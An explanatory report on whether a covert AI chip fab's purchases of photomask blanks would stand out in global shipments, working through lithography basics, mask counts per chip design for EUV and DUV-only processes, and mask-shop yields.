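# Would a hidden AI chip fab's demand for photomask blanks show up in world shipments?

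## Masks, blanks and pellicles, and why an inspector might count them

A computer chip is a stack of patterned layers, and chip plants (fabs) print the pattern of nearly every layer with light. A photomask, or mask, is a plate that carries one pattern. Light passes through it or reflects off it and prints that pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Every mask starts as a mask blank, a coated plate with no pattern yet, and only a few firms sell blanks for advanced chips.

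Researchers who study international AI agreements have proposed monitoring what fabs buy, so that no state could secretly run a plant making AI chips. Such a plant would have to buy mask blanks, directly or through a contractor. Whether its purchases would stand out in world shipments depends partly on how masks are made and used.

### How a fab prints a layer

To print a layer, a fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a film that changes chemically where light strikes it. A machine called a scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the film at a quarter of its size, exposing one rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time until it has covered the wafer. Developing the resist uncovers parts of the surface, which the fab then etches, implants with atoms or fills with metal. It strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer.

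An advanced chip goes through this cycle several dozen times. Each lithography step uses one mask, according to *AI/ML Algorithms and Applications in VLSI Design and Technology* (2022), a survey of machine learning in chipmaking. If a fab splits a very fine layer over two exposures, that layer needs two masks. All the masks needed to make one chip design are called a mask set.

A large AI processor nearly fills the area a scanner exposes at once, so a mask often holds a single copy of it. That mask still prints every copy on every wafer, and with care it lasts for many thousands of wafers. A fab's need for masks therefore depends mainly on how many designs it makes and how often it changes them, and only weakly on how many chips it makes. This makes mask demand a poor measure of chip output, which is what an inspector mainly wants to know.

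### From blank to mask

The blank supplier starts with a square plate of very pure glass, 152 mm on a side and a little over 6 mm thick. It polishes the plate, deposits thin films on it in a vacuum chamber, checks it for defects and usually adds a layer of resist that reacts to electrons. It sells the blanks to mask shops, which turn them into masks, so an inspector counting blanks would look first at mask shops' purchases. The largest chipmakers run their own mask shops, and other firms order masks from independent ones.

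At the mask shop, an electron-beam writer draws the pattern in the resist. Even the newest writers, which use hundreds of thousands of beams at once, can take many hours to write an advanced mask. The shop then develops the resist, etches away the uncovered film with a plasma and cleans the plate.

An inspection machine scans the result and compares it with the design file or with a matching part of the same mask. Technicians can repair many small faults with a fine electron beam, using different gases to remove surplus film or deposit missing film. If the faults are beyond repair, the shop scraps the plate and starts again on a fresh blank. A fab's blank demand is the number of blanks its masks use up in a year. It is larger than the number of masks the fab receives because it includes scrapped plates, as well as test masks, which never print a product.

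The pellicle is a thin membrane that the mask shop mounts on a frame a few millimetres above the pattern. A speck of dust on the mask would print a fault on every chip, but on the pellicle it is out of focus and usually does no harm. Pellicles wear out under the light, so a fab can need new pellicles without needing new masks.

### Two kinds of blank

Advanced fabs use both deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, with wavelengths down to 193 nm, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, whose 13.5 nm light prints finer features in one exposure.

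A DUV blank is a plate of quartz glass, which transmits the light, coated with a film that blocks or weakens it. The film is typically chromium, or a molybdenum-silicon compound that lets through a few per cent of the light and shifts its waves by half a cycle, which sharpens the edges of the printed lines. The mask shop etches openings in the film to let the light through.

None of this works at 13.5 nm, because quartz absorbs the light, as do air and almost every other material, so an EUV blank has to be a mirror. The supplier starts with a glass that hardly expands when it warms, since the mask absorbs about a third of the light that hits it and heats up. It coats the glass with 40 or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon films. Each pair is about 7 nm thick, roughly half the wavelength, so the weak reflections from successive pairs are in phase and add up to around two thirds of the incoming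 light. The supplier then adds a protective cap, usually ruthenium, and an absorbing film, usually based on tantalum. The mask shop etches its pattern into the absorber and leaves the mirror intact.

These blanks are hard to make because a bump or pit a nanometre or two in height or depth beneath the mirror disturbs all the films above it. The shop has no practical way to remove such a flaw afterwards, but if there are only a few, it can shift the pattern so that absorber covers them.

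EUV and DUV blanks are not interchangeable. A fab making the most advanced chips typically needs both, with EUV masks for the finest layers and DUV masks for the rest. A fab without EUV scanners can still print quite fine features by splitting a layer over several DUV exposures, each with its own mask. It would need only DUV blanks, so an inspector who tracked only the trade in EUV blanks would miss its demand.

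### Proposals to watch what a fab buys

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft text for an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training above a set amount of computation, gather existing AI chips into monitored sites and track each new chip from the fab to its data centre. Chips from a hidden fab, one that a state has not declared as the agreement requires, would escape this tracking.

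The damage a hidden fab could do depends on what else monitoring has missed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the draft's authors work, later published a post on covert projects. Its author guessed that monitoring would miss AI chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 Nvidia H100 processors, and expected that number to fall over time as chips wear out. A hidden fab would keep adding new ones.

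The idea of looking for such a fab through its suppliers is older. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists monitoring fab suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of materials or machines as one way to detect undeclared fabs. The others are satellites and similar intelligence tools, to spot construction, and challenge inspections, to settle suspicions about a particular site. Baker would also watch the purchases of declared fabs, to catch any that make more chips than they report. He presents the scheme to show that methods with a history in nuclear arms control could do most of the verification, and says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion.

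That history is only partly encouraging. The nuclear deal with Iran required the country to get UN Security Council approval for a wide range of nuclear-related purchases abroad, which Baker counts as the deal's one new monitoring mechanism. Purchase records have also exposed a false account by Syria. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that it wanted certain material to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Still, Baker found that in Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of undeclared facilities mainly or entirely through tips from intelligence services. The Syrian shipping documents helped test an existing suspicion, whereas a worldwide count of blanks would have to raise one by itself, which is harder.

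Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to expose an attempt. They also list tracking raw materials and component parts as a possible measure. They rate its feasibility as medium, with one to three years to set it up, generously assuming political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They say they have low confidence in most of their ratings.

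Their main reservation is that raw materials may not be specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. This applies fairly strongly to blanks, because an unpatterned plate could become a mask for an AI processor or a phone chip, and nothing about the plate shows which.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue more firmly, in *How to Catch a GPU*, that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain so in the coming years. They think the problem would grow if progress in AI lowered the amount of computation that counts as dangerous, because smaller and simpler plants would then be enough. They would respond by tracking chipmaking equipment. Their table of measures to prevent uncontrolled production, drawn from eight proposed agreements, has rows for equipment export controls, fab inspections and chip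 tracking but none for fab materials. Scher and Thiergart's report is among the eight, so a broader row probably covers them.

If they are right, counting blanks is a backup safeguard, useful mainly if building a fab in secret proves easier than expected or becomes easier.

### What the texts say about materials

Article VI of the draft agreement, on chip production, covers manufacturing inputs briefly. The coalition's technical body would coordinate monitoring of chip plants and of "key inputs to chip production", so that "unmonitored supply chains are not established". In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the fabrication of processors and of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips depend on), then the later assembly steps, along with key inputs. Their example of a key input is the EUV scanner.

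The article's rules on transfers cover chips and chipmaking equipment. Members could transfer equipment to each other only if the coalition's executive council agreed by consensus, and sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. The article has no matching paragraph for materials, although the paper's overview of the agreement lists export controls on "chip manufacturing inputs" among its components. The monitoring methods are left for an annex that has not been written yet.

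*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes restricting material inputs and gives silicon wafers as the example. Mask blanks don't appear in that proposal, Baker's list, Scher and Thiergart's entry on raw materials, or Article VI and its notes. None of these passages gives a figure for how much a hidden fab would have to buy, so the case for watching its inputs has so far been made without anyone checking whether the quantities are large enough to detect.

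Blanks are still a reasonable thing for an inspector to count. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that monitoring chip production is feasible because few plants make the chips and a handful of suppliers provide the critical inputs, and that it would become substantially harder if the supply chain spread out. Blanks come from few suppliers, and no fab can make a conventional mask without one. But blanks that a hiding state got from a domestic supplier would not appear in export records, and MIRI's post concedes that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

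The closest published approach to a numerical test concerns imports. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments search customs data for unusual movements of critical hardware, equipment or raw materials. Wasil, Reed and colleagues argue that a sudden surge of AI chips or other critical components into a region of concern, far beyond what its declared facilities are known to need, would indicate a violation, but note that a state could evade the test by making its chips domestically.

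An inspector could make the same comparison for blanks, checking those a buyer received against its finished masks, scrapped plates and stock. This can be called blank accounting. MIRI's post describes something similar inside declared fabs, where inspectors would count chip components at each stage of production and confirm that defective parts were properly disposed of.

### The question as a ratio

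Blank accounting needs access to the buyers. An analyst without that access has an estimate of world shipments and an estimate of what a hidden fab would use. Let B be the fab's blank demand in a year and S the world's shipments of the same kind of blank in that year. The quantity of interest is

R = B / S

with one value for EUV blanks and another for DUV blanks. Adding the two together would bury the small EUV trade in the much larger trade in DUV plates.

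Whether the hidden fab's demand would show up depends on more than the size of R. If suppliers report all their sales, S already includes the fab's blanks, and an analyst can notice them only by knowing what S would have been without them. That figure is uncertain because outsiders estimate shipments, often from incomplete data, rather than count them. It is also uncertain because shipments rise and fall from year to year for ordinary reasons, as chipmakers launch designs, build plants or run down their stocks.

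Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the world ships 1,000 blanks of one kind in a year and the hidden fab takes 20, so that R is 2%. Suppose also that the analyst's estimate of shipments is typically off by 10%, and that unpredictable changes in ordinary business move the total by another 8%. If the two errors are independent, they combine to about 13% (the square root of 10² + 8²), or roughly 130 blanks, so a discrepancy of 20 would not stand out. For the fab's purchases even to equal the typical error, the fab would have to take more than six times as many blanks, or the analyst would have to know the expected total to within 2%.

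## Counting the masks in one AI chip design

Estimating a hidden fab's demand for blanks starts with the number of masks in one chip design. Chipmakers rarely publish that number, so outside analysts work it out from conference slides, surveys of mask makers and chips they have cut open. Their totals for the same process can differ by 10% or more.

### Layers, exposures and masks

Published figures often mix up layers, exposures and masks. A layer is one level of the finished chip, such as one level of metal wires. Each exposure normally needs its own mask, and some dense layers take several exposures, so a chip design has more masks than layers.

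If a process has L layers, and layer i takes mᵢ masks, the mask set contains

M = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_L

masks. For most layers m is 1. An advanced chip has a dozen or more levels of wiring, and the upper ones are coarse enough for a single exposure each. The extra masks go to the densest parts of the chip: the transistors, the contacts that connect them to the wiring, the lowest few levels of wires, and the vias, which are vertical plugs joining one level to the next.

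Kasprowicz, in *EUV Mask Technology and Economics*, a talk from around 2017, modelled a 7 nm process with 67 layers. (Names such as "7 nm" refer to generations of manufacturing process and no longer give the size of anything on the chip.) He also quoted a projection from the research firm Gartner that a typical 7 nm design would need more than 80 masks without EUV. Together, these figures suggest that at least 13 of those masks would be for repeat exposures of layers that already had a mask.

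### One metal layer, printed several ways

A fab needs several exposures when wires are too close together for one. Wire spacing is usually measured by pitch, the distance from the middle of one wire to the middle of the next. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) examined a phone processor that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had made for Huawei without EUV. Some of the processor's middle levels of wiring had pitches of 80 to 82 nm, about the tightest a single DUV exposure can print. The finest level had a pitch of 32.5 nm.

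The low levels of wiring in a 7 nm-class chip typically have a pitch of about 40 nm. The simplest way to print such a layer with DUV is to put every other wire on one mask and the remaining wires on another, so that each mask has a pitch of 80 nm. The fab exposes and etches the first set of wires, coats the wafer again, then exposes and etches the second set in the gaps. Chipmakers call this form of double patterning "litho-etch-litho-etch". According to an analysis on the industry forum SemiWiki, 14 nm processes used it for their three lowest metal layers.

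Triple patterning adds a third mask, and quadruple patterning can add a fourth. By simple division, a layer should need three masks only when its pitch falls below 40 nm. But in real layouts, wire ends and gaps can be too close together even where the parallel wires are not, and the SemiWiki analyst estimates that a complicated layer starts to need triple patterning at a pitch of about 51 nm.

Each exposure also has to line up with the ones before it. A scanner's alignment is off by a nanometre or more, and at tight pitches a small error can bring two wires too close together. Self-aligned patterning avoids much of this problem by using the thickness of a film to set the spacing. In self-aligned double patterning, the fab uses one mask to print temporary ridges 80 nm apart. It coats them with a thin film, then etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of the ridges.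 Removing the ridges leaves two thin walls for each one. These walls are 40 nm apart and act as the stencil for the wires. Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats the film step on those walls to make four lines for every original ridge.

So even in quadruple patterning, one mask can draw all the lines. But the lines come out as long unbroken stripes, and a circuit needs wires that stop and start. The fab has to cut the stripes with further exposures, each with its own cut mask. Where the cuts are too close together for one exposure, the fab spreads them over several.

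The SemiWiki analyst applied this to SMIC's chips using the spacing of wires and gaps in images of the chips. For the lowest metal layer of N+2, a 7 nm-class process that SMIC has used since 2023, the analyst inferred one mask for the stripes and three for the cuts. Two levels higher, where small gaps are rarer, a hybrid method with two wire masks and one cut mask would be enough. A protective film around the first set of wires keeps the second set from touching it. The wire masks can include the larger gaps, which saves two cut masks.

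On SMIC's newer N+3 process, the stripes in the lowest layer are close enough together to need self-aligned quadruple patterning. The layer also needs three or four cut masks, depending on whether SMIC uses films that let it make each cut larger. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has shown a 5 nm version of this layer printed with five DUV exposures, which the analyst interprets as one for the stripes and four for the cuts.

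An EUV scanner can print the 40 nm layer, gaps included, in one exposure.

| Method for one dense metal layer | Masks that draw wires | Cut masks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double patterning, two exposures | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Triple patterning, three exposures | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Self-aligned double patterning | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Hybrid of two exposures and a protective film | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Self-aligned quadruple patterning | 1 | 3–4 | 4–5 |
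| Single EUV exposure | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The number of cut masks depends on the layout, so another chip could need more or fewer. The inferences about SMIC are also uncertain. Ahmad and Wagner think N+3's second metal layer is consistent with double patterning, but the SemiWiki analyst concluded that it was made with quadruple patterning. This disagreement hardly affects the mask count, because one mask draws the stripes either way.

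Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV* puts the limit of single-exposure EUV at a pitch of around 28 to 30 nm. Below that, fabs need two or more EUV masks for a layer. They may also use two masks where one would work, because a single exposure at a tight pitch can need more than twice the light and occupy a very expensive scanner for longer. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) concludes that chipmakers will keep using multiple patterning alongside EUV.

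### Published totals

The eBeam Initiative, an industry group concerned with mask making, surveyed ten mask makers about their work from the third quarter of 2016 to the second quarter of 2017. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*, the average set had 25 masks at 130 nm and above, 65 at 11 to under 16 nm, and 76 at 7 to under 11 nm. These figures are old and predate any chipmaker's use of EUV in volume production, but they are still useful because they come from the firms that made the masks. The Gartner figures in Kasprowicz's talk are similar, with about 52 masks at 28 nm and 66 at 14 nm for designs with 11 levels of metal.

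Much of the public evidence on 5 nm mask counts goes back to one bar chart that TSMC showed at an engineering conference in December 2019. The chart gives mask counts only as multiples of the 16 nm count. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* measured the height of the bars and got 1.31 for 10 nm, 1.45 for 7 nm, 1.35 for 5 nm and 1.91 for a hypothetical 5 nm process without EUV. WikiChip Fuse converted these ratios to mask counts by assuming that a 16 nm set has about 60 masks.

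AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* also started from 60 masks but gave a higher count at 7 nm and a lower one at 5 nm. Cadence, which sells chip design software, published a third count of about 75 masks at 5 nm and over 100 without EUV.

The last column below shows how much the starting assumption matters. It applies WikiChip Fuse's ratios to Gartner's count of 66 masks for a design on 14 nm, a process similar to TSMC's 16 nm.

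| Process | WikiChip Fuse | AnandTech | WikiChip Fuse's ratios, starting from 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 60 | 60 | 66 |
| 10 nm | 78 | 80–85 | 86 |
| 7 nm, DUV only | 87 | 90–95 | 96 |
| 5 nm, with EUV | 81 | 75–80 | 89 |
| 5 nm, DUV only (hypothetical) | 115 | 110 or more | 126 |

WikiChip Fuse's two 5 nm totals differ by 34 masks, which roughly fits TSMC's description of the process. TSMC said that more than ten EUV layers in its 5 nm process replaced at least four times as many DUV layers. If 11 EUV masks each replaced four DUV masks, the set would shrink by 33.

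Some of the remaining spread is real, because designers using the same process can choose different numbers of wiring levels and transistor types, and both choices change the mask count. Ahmad and Wagner compared Huawei's processor with a small budget chip that TSMC made on a process of similar density. The budget chip had fewer wiring levels and switched to very coarse wires by the tenth, while Huawei's kept fine wires for two more levels. A large AI processor needs a lot of wiring to move data and power across the die, so its mask count is probably toward the upper end for its process.

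### How many of the masks are EUV

The EUV part of the count is better documented, and for recent processes it is the only part that is public. Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology* reports up to four EUV layers for TSMC's second-generation 7 nm process and up to 14 for 5 nm. It also quotes Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, which makes all EUV scanners, as expecting more than 20 at 3 nm.

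TSMC has several versions of 3 nm. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, put the original version at about 25 EUV layers and N3E, the cheaper one that most customers were expected to use, at 19. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* attributes the figure of 25 to outside analysts rather than to TSMC. TrendForce relayed a press report that put Samsung's EUV layers at 20 for 3 nm, in the high twenties for 2 nm and above 30 for 1.4 nm.

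An "EUV layer" in these sources may not be the same as an EUV mask. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel and Ahmad work, says that TSMC prints one layer with more than one EUV exposure at 5 nm and does so for several layers at 3 nm. If 19 or 25 counted only physical layers, the number of masks would be higher. But Patel and Ahmad's account suggests that they are counting exposures, and so masks. They say that N3E went back to single exposures for six layers (the contacts, two via layers and three metal layers), which matches the drop from 25 to 19. The match could be a coincidence, because in its conference paper TSMC mentions only three layers that went from double to single EUV patterning.

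Public mask totals seem to stop at 5 nm, so a 3 nm total has to be estimated from the 5 nm set. On WikiChip Fuse's reading, that set has 81 masks, of which 14 are EUV and 67 are DUV. Moving to 20 EUV masks would raise the total to 87 if the six new masks replaced nothing, and would leave it at 81 if each replaced one DUV mask. At 5 nm, TSMC replaced four DUV masks with each EUV mask, but that ratio can't simply be applied again, because wires and transistors also get smaller at 3 nm and some of the new EUV masks are needed for that.

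Most of the masks in the set are still for DUV. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, immersion DUV scanners, which have water between the lens and the wafer, print most layers on every advanced chip.

### A fab without EUV

SMIC makes dense chips with DUV alone because export controls keep it from buying EUV scanners. Ahmad and Wagner measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre in its N+3 process, compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses some EUV. The teardown firm TechInsights found N+3 significantly less dense than the commercial 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

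SMIC needs more masks to get there. By the SemiWiki analyst's count, the four lowest metal layers of N+3 take 14 or 15 masks in total, compared with four if each layer were printed with a single EUV exposure. The vias between these layers can need about as many masks as the wires do. TSMC's first 7 nm process, which also used no EUV, took somewhere between 87 and 95 masks, and N+3 should need at least that many because its lowest metal layer is tighter. A 5 nm-class process would take around 115. In *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, a Semiconductor Engineering panel discussion, Aki Fujimura of the mask software company D2S recalled that mask counts had already passed 100 in some cases before EUV arrived.

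TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* has a better figure for N+3, since it reconstructs the complete mask set. An agency that wanted to count blanks could buy the report.

SMIC also makes AI chips this way. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 of its Ascend AI processors in 2025, using dies from SMIC's 7 nm-class lines and an earlier stock made by TSMC. They called SMIC's yields poor but judged that a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity could produce more than a million dies. Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction.

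A state trying to hide a fab would probably find DUV scanners easier to get than EUV machines. ASML shipped 131 immersion DUV scanners and 48 EUV machines in 2025, and Patel and colleagues note that older immersion models capable of making 7 nm-class chips could still go to China.

A fab with EUV and a DUV-only fab would affect the trade in blanks differently. With EUV, a set of 80 masks might consist of 60 DUV and 20 EUV masks. A DUV-only fab would need about 90 DUV masks for a 7 nm-class chip, 50% more than the EUV fab's 60, or about 115 for a 5 nm-class chip.

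Nearly all its additional masks would also be immersion masks, the more demanding kind of DUV mask, because multiple patterning applies to the finest layers. DUV masks for coarse layers are simpler. In Kasprowicz's cost model, a mask for the older "dry" scanners cost $65,000, an immersion mask $165,000 and an EUV mask $500,000. Those prices are almost a decade old, but the ordering is unlikely to have changed. An analyst would have a better chance of noticing the extra masks in DUV shipments broken down by grade than in the total.

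### The other dies in the package

An AI accelerator package contains several pieces of silicon, including the main logic die, and each different design needs its own mask set. Using two copies of the same die adds no masks. Huawei does something close to this, since its 910B and 910C accelerators can use the same die.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the main die. Each stack has a base die at the bottom that handles traffic between the memory and the processor. Memory makers have traditionally built base dies with their own memory processes, though for the newest generation some order them from a contract chipmaker. A base die made on an older logic process of 28 to 16 nm would take roughly 50 to 60 masks, all DUV. The memory dies above it are a separate product, made in a different kind of plant. According to Semiconductor Engineering, memory makers use EUV selectively in these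 stacks, while DUV remains dominant for the core memory layers.

An interposer is a slab of silicon that lies under the whole package and carries the wires between the main die and the memory. A bridge does the same job with a small piece of silicon under the edges of two neighbouring dies. Both usually contain only a few levels of fairly coarse wiring and can use cheap, older-grade masks. Ten masks is a reasonable guess for either. Interposers are often larger than the area a scanner can expose at once, though. TSMC was already offering them at twice that size in 2020, and an interposer that large needs about 20 masks if its two halves differ.

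Some designs also move the input-output circuits, which connect the chip to the outside world, onto a separate die. These circuits gain little from smaller transistors, so a chipmaker can make them on an older process, with perhaps 60 masks at 16 nm or 87 at 7 nm. Chipmakers don't always use an older process, though. AMD's MI350X accelerator puts its input-output circuits and much of its cache in active dies underneath the compute dies, and Ahmad and Wagner describe its successor, the MI450X, as a 2 nm die on top of a 3 nm one. The lower die would then need a second full set of EUV masks.

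The larger figures, 87 masks for the input-output die, 60 for the base die and 20 for the interposer, total nearly 170, more than twice the set for the main die. A hidden fab could avoid most or all of them. It could keep the input-output circuits on the main die, as many AI chips do, and it could buy or stockpile memory whose base-die masks someone else has already made. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers accumulated 13 million memory stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C processors, and that Samsung shipped seven million of them in the month between the announcement of US controls and their enforcement.

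### High-NA EUV and large dies

ASML has begun selling EUV scanners with a higher numerical aperture (NA), which means their optics use a wider cone of light and can print finer detail. At the usual fourfold reduction, the wider cone would strike the mask at angles where it reflects poorly, so the new optics shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction. With masks of the present size, each exposure covers 26 by 16.5 mm, half the previous area.

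A phone processor fits in that field. A big AI die doesn't, so the fab has to stitch it together from two exposures with different masks. Whether this adds masks overall depends on what high-NA replaces. Tom's Hardware's *Intel has championed High-NA EUV chipmaking tools* (2025) describes Intel using one high-NA exposure in place of three ordinary EUV exposures on a metal layer. SemiAnalysis explains that two of the three were for making cuts. The change saves two masks for a small die but only one for a large die, which needs two high-NA masks. If high-NA replaced two ordinary exposures, the large die would save no masks, and if it replaced only one, the large die would need an additional mask. IBM's cost simulations suggest fabs will mostly avoid that last case, because high-NA was worthwhile in the simulations only where it eliminated three or more exposures.

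High-NA EUV makes little difference to AI chips for now. TrendForce's *ASML Expands High-NA EUV Push with TSMC, Samsung and Intel* (2026) reports that Intel uses it on selected layers of some laptop processors. TSMC (2026) plans to use it in volume production from 2030, at first with today's 6-inch masks. TSMC and ASML want to introduce 12-inch masks by 2033. These would make stitching unnecessary but would need a new kind of blank, which analysts would have to count separately.

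### Low, central and high counts

The estimates that follow use a central case of 80 masks, 20 of them EUV. The total is within the 75 to 81 masks that analysts have published for 5 nm, but a 5 nm process uses at most 14 EUV masks. The EUV count is closer to 3 nm, for which reported EUV counts are 19 to 25 and building up from the 5 nm set gives a total of 81 to 87. The central case may therefore be a few masks too low for a 3 nm chip, and it has about six too many EUV masks for a 5 nm chip. Errors of this size affect the estimates less than whether the fab uses EUV or only DUV.

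The low EUV case is a 5 nm set with just enough EUV layers to match TSMC's "more than ten". The high EUV case combines the 28 EUV masks of a 2 nm process with all 67 DUV masks of the 5 nm set. For the DUV-only fab, the low counts come from Gartner at 7 nm and Cadence at 5 nm. The high counts start from 66 masks at 14 nm, with a few more added at 7 nm for SMIC's tighter layers. The central case leaves out the other dies in the package, on the assumption that the hidden fab makes only the main one.

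| Masks in one design | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main die, fab with EUV | 75 (11 EUV) | 80 (20 EUV) | 95 (28 EUV) |
| Main die, DUV only, 7 nm class | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Main die, DUV only, 5 nm class | 100 | 115 | 126 |
| Other dies, if the fab makes them | 0 | 0 | about 170 (up to 20 EUV) |

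## From masks to blanks: scrap, remakes and design revisions

The central case of 80 masks counts only finished, working masks. Supplying them takes more than 80 blanks, because mask shops spoil some plates and fabs send back or wear out some masks. Fabs also keep duplicates, and designers who correct a chip need new masks for every layer they change. A fab also needs test masks before it makes its first product. Mask makers have published fairly good figures for spoiled plates but much less about the rest.

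### Plates that fail in the mask shop

A mask shop that delivers a share y of the plates it starts uses an average of 1/y blanks per delivered mask. That is two blanks at a yield of 50% and 1.06 at 94%.

The best figures for EUV mask yield come from the eBeam Initiative's surveys of mask makers. The reported average was 64.3% in the year to June 2017 (Semiconductor Engineering), 72% a year later (Semiconductor Digest, 2018), 74% the year after that (Semiconductor Engineering, 2019) and then 91% (eBeam Initiative, 2020).

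| Survey period | EUV mask yield | Blanks used for 20 EUV masks |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 to June 2017 | 64.3% | 31 |
| July 2017 to June 2018 | 72% | 28 |
| July 2018 to June 2019 | 74% | 27 |
| July 2019 to June 2020 | 91% | 22 |

The last jump probably reflects both real progress and a change in which companies answered the survey. Progress is plausible because Samsung and TSMC were already making 7 nm chips with EUV by 2019, and mask makers more than doubled their use of multi-beam writers in the following year. But Semiconductor Engineering's *2019-2020 Mask Maker Survey Results* notes that the ten companies in the 2020 survey differed from the previous year's group. Few companies make EUV masks, so one of them joining or leaving could move the average by several points.

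No newer figure for EUV mask yield seems to be public. The eBeam Initiative still surveys industry opinion about the mask market, but that doesn't measure how many plates a shop scraps. Yields may have risen since 2020 as shops gained experience and better inspection machines, and may have fallen on the hardest layers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, Ezequiel Russell of the memory maker Micron said that tighter specifications lower yield and lead to more repairs even when the features and materials stay the same. He was talking about DUV masks, but EUV specifications are tightening too. A range of 80% to 95% would cover most of this uncertainty. Making 20 EUV masks takes 25 blanks at 80% yield and 21 at 95%, a difference of only four.

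A hidden fab might do worse than that. Most EUV masks come from chipmakers' own shops, according to Chan-Uk Jeon, who used to run one at Samsung (Semiconductor Engineering, *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key*, 2025). Naoya Hayashi of DNP, a Japanese company that sells masks to other firms, said in 2024 that DNP was not yet supplying defect-free EUV masks (Semiconductor Engineering, *Luminary Panel Sees Progress In EUV Pellicle Adoption As Critical For EUV*). A hidden fab would therefore have trouble ordering EUV masks from an independent shop, even without the risk of exposure. If it opened its own mask shop, its first years might be closer to the 64.3% of 2017 than to the 91% of 2020.

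The usual figure for DUV mask yield is 94%. *2018 mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (Fujimura and Willis, 2018) reported that yield for two years running, and *2019 Mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (Fujimura and Willis, 2019) found about the same. Both figures cover all masks, but EUV masks were under 0.5% of the total in 2019, so the average almost entirely reflects DUV masks.

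The average yield also mostly reflects easy masks. Laser writers produced 74% of the masks in the 2018 survey, and shops use them mainly for coarse patterns. Shops used about 106.4 blanks for every 100 masks delivered. If the laser-written masks had a yield of 98%, those 74 masks would have taken 75.5 blanks, leaving 30.9 for the other 26 masks, a yield of 84%.

The 98% is invented, but any figure above 94% for the coarse masks means that the fine ones had a below-average yield. At an 84% yield, 60 DUV masks would need 71 blanks instead of 64, and a DUV-only fab's 90 masks would need 107 instead of 96. The true numbers are probably in between, because even an advanced set contains some coarse masks.

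### Repair and reuse

After technicians repair a plate, they examine what is left of the fault under a microscope that imitates a scanner's optics, as *EUV mask technologies* (2024) explains. They use the image's contrast, and the way it changes with focus, to estimate whether the fault would print on a wafer. If it wouldn't, the shop can leave it alone.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 plates have a serious fault at first inspection and that technicians can fix 30 of them. The yield is then 90%. Without repair it would be 60%, and 20 good masks would take about 33 blanks rather than 22. Repair also saves time on the mask writer, since multi-beam machines averaged about 12 hours per mask in the 2020 survey. A shop that couldn't get modern repair and inspection machines would use noticeably more blanks. Repair and inspection remain the critical bottleneck in mask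 making, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*.

A yield based on delivered masks already includes plates saved by repair, so an analyst who starts from 91% or 94% should not subtract them again.

If a shop finds a writing error before etching, it can strip the resist, coat the plate again and start over, at some risk of adding defects. After etching, the error is in the film itself. If the shop can't repair it, reusing the plate means stripping it to bare glass, polishing it and depositing new films, which is close to making a new blank. This is practical for quartz plates that will go to less demanding uses, but much harder for EUV plates, which would also need a new mirror.

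There don't seem to be public figures on how often mask shops reuse advanced plates. The cautious assumption is that they lose every rejected plate, which may slightly overstate the number of blanks they need. A state trying to buy fewer blanks could recycle more plates and accept lower quality.

EUV blanks also arrive with defects, and the absorber pattern for one layer may cover a blank's defects when the pattern for another would not. Noriaki Nakayamada of NuFlare, which makes mask writers, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *High-NA EUV Complicates EUV Photomask Future* (2022) that working around defects increases the number of EUV blanks a shop needs. Some of the extra blanks are probably kept in stock rather than wasted, since a shop may be able to use a blank that is wrong for one layer on another.

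### Returned and worn-out masks

Fabs sometimes send back a mask that the shop thought was good. In the 2017 survey, the leading cause was errors in data preparation, at 28% of returns. Data preparation converts the designer's layout into instructions for the mask writer and adds small distortions that make the pattern print correctly. A mistake at this stage can give a perfectly made mask the wrong pattern, and the shop then has to correct the file and use another blank.

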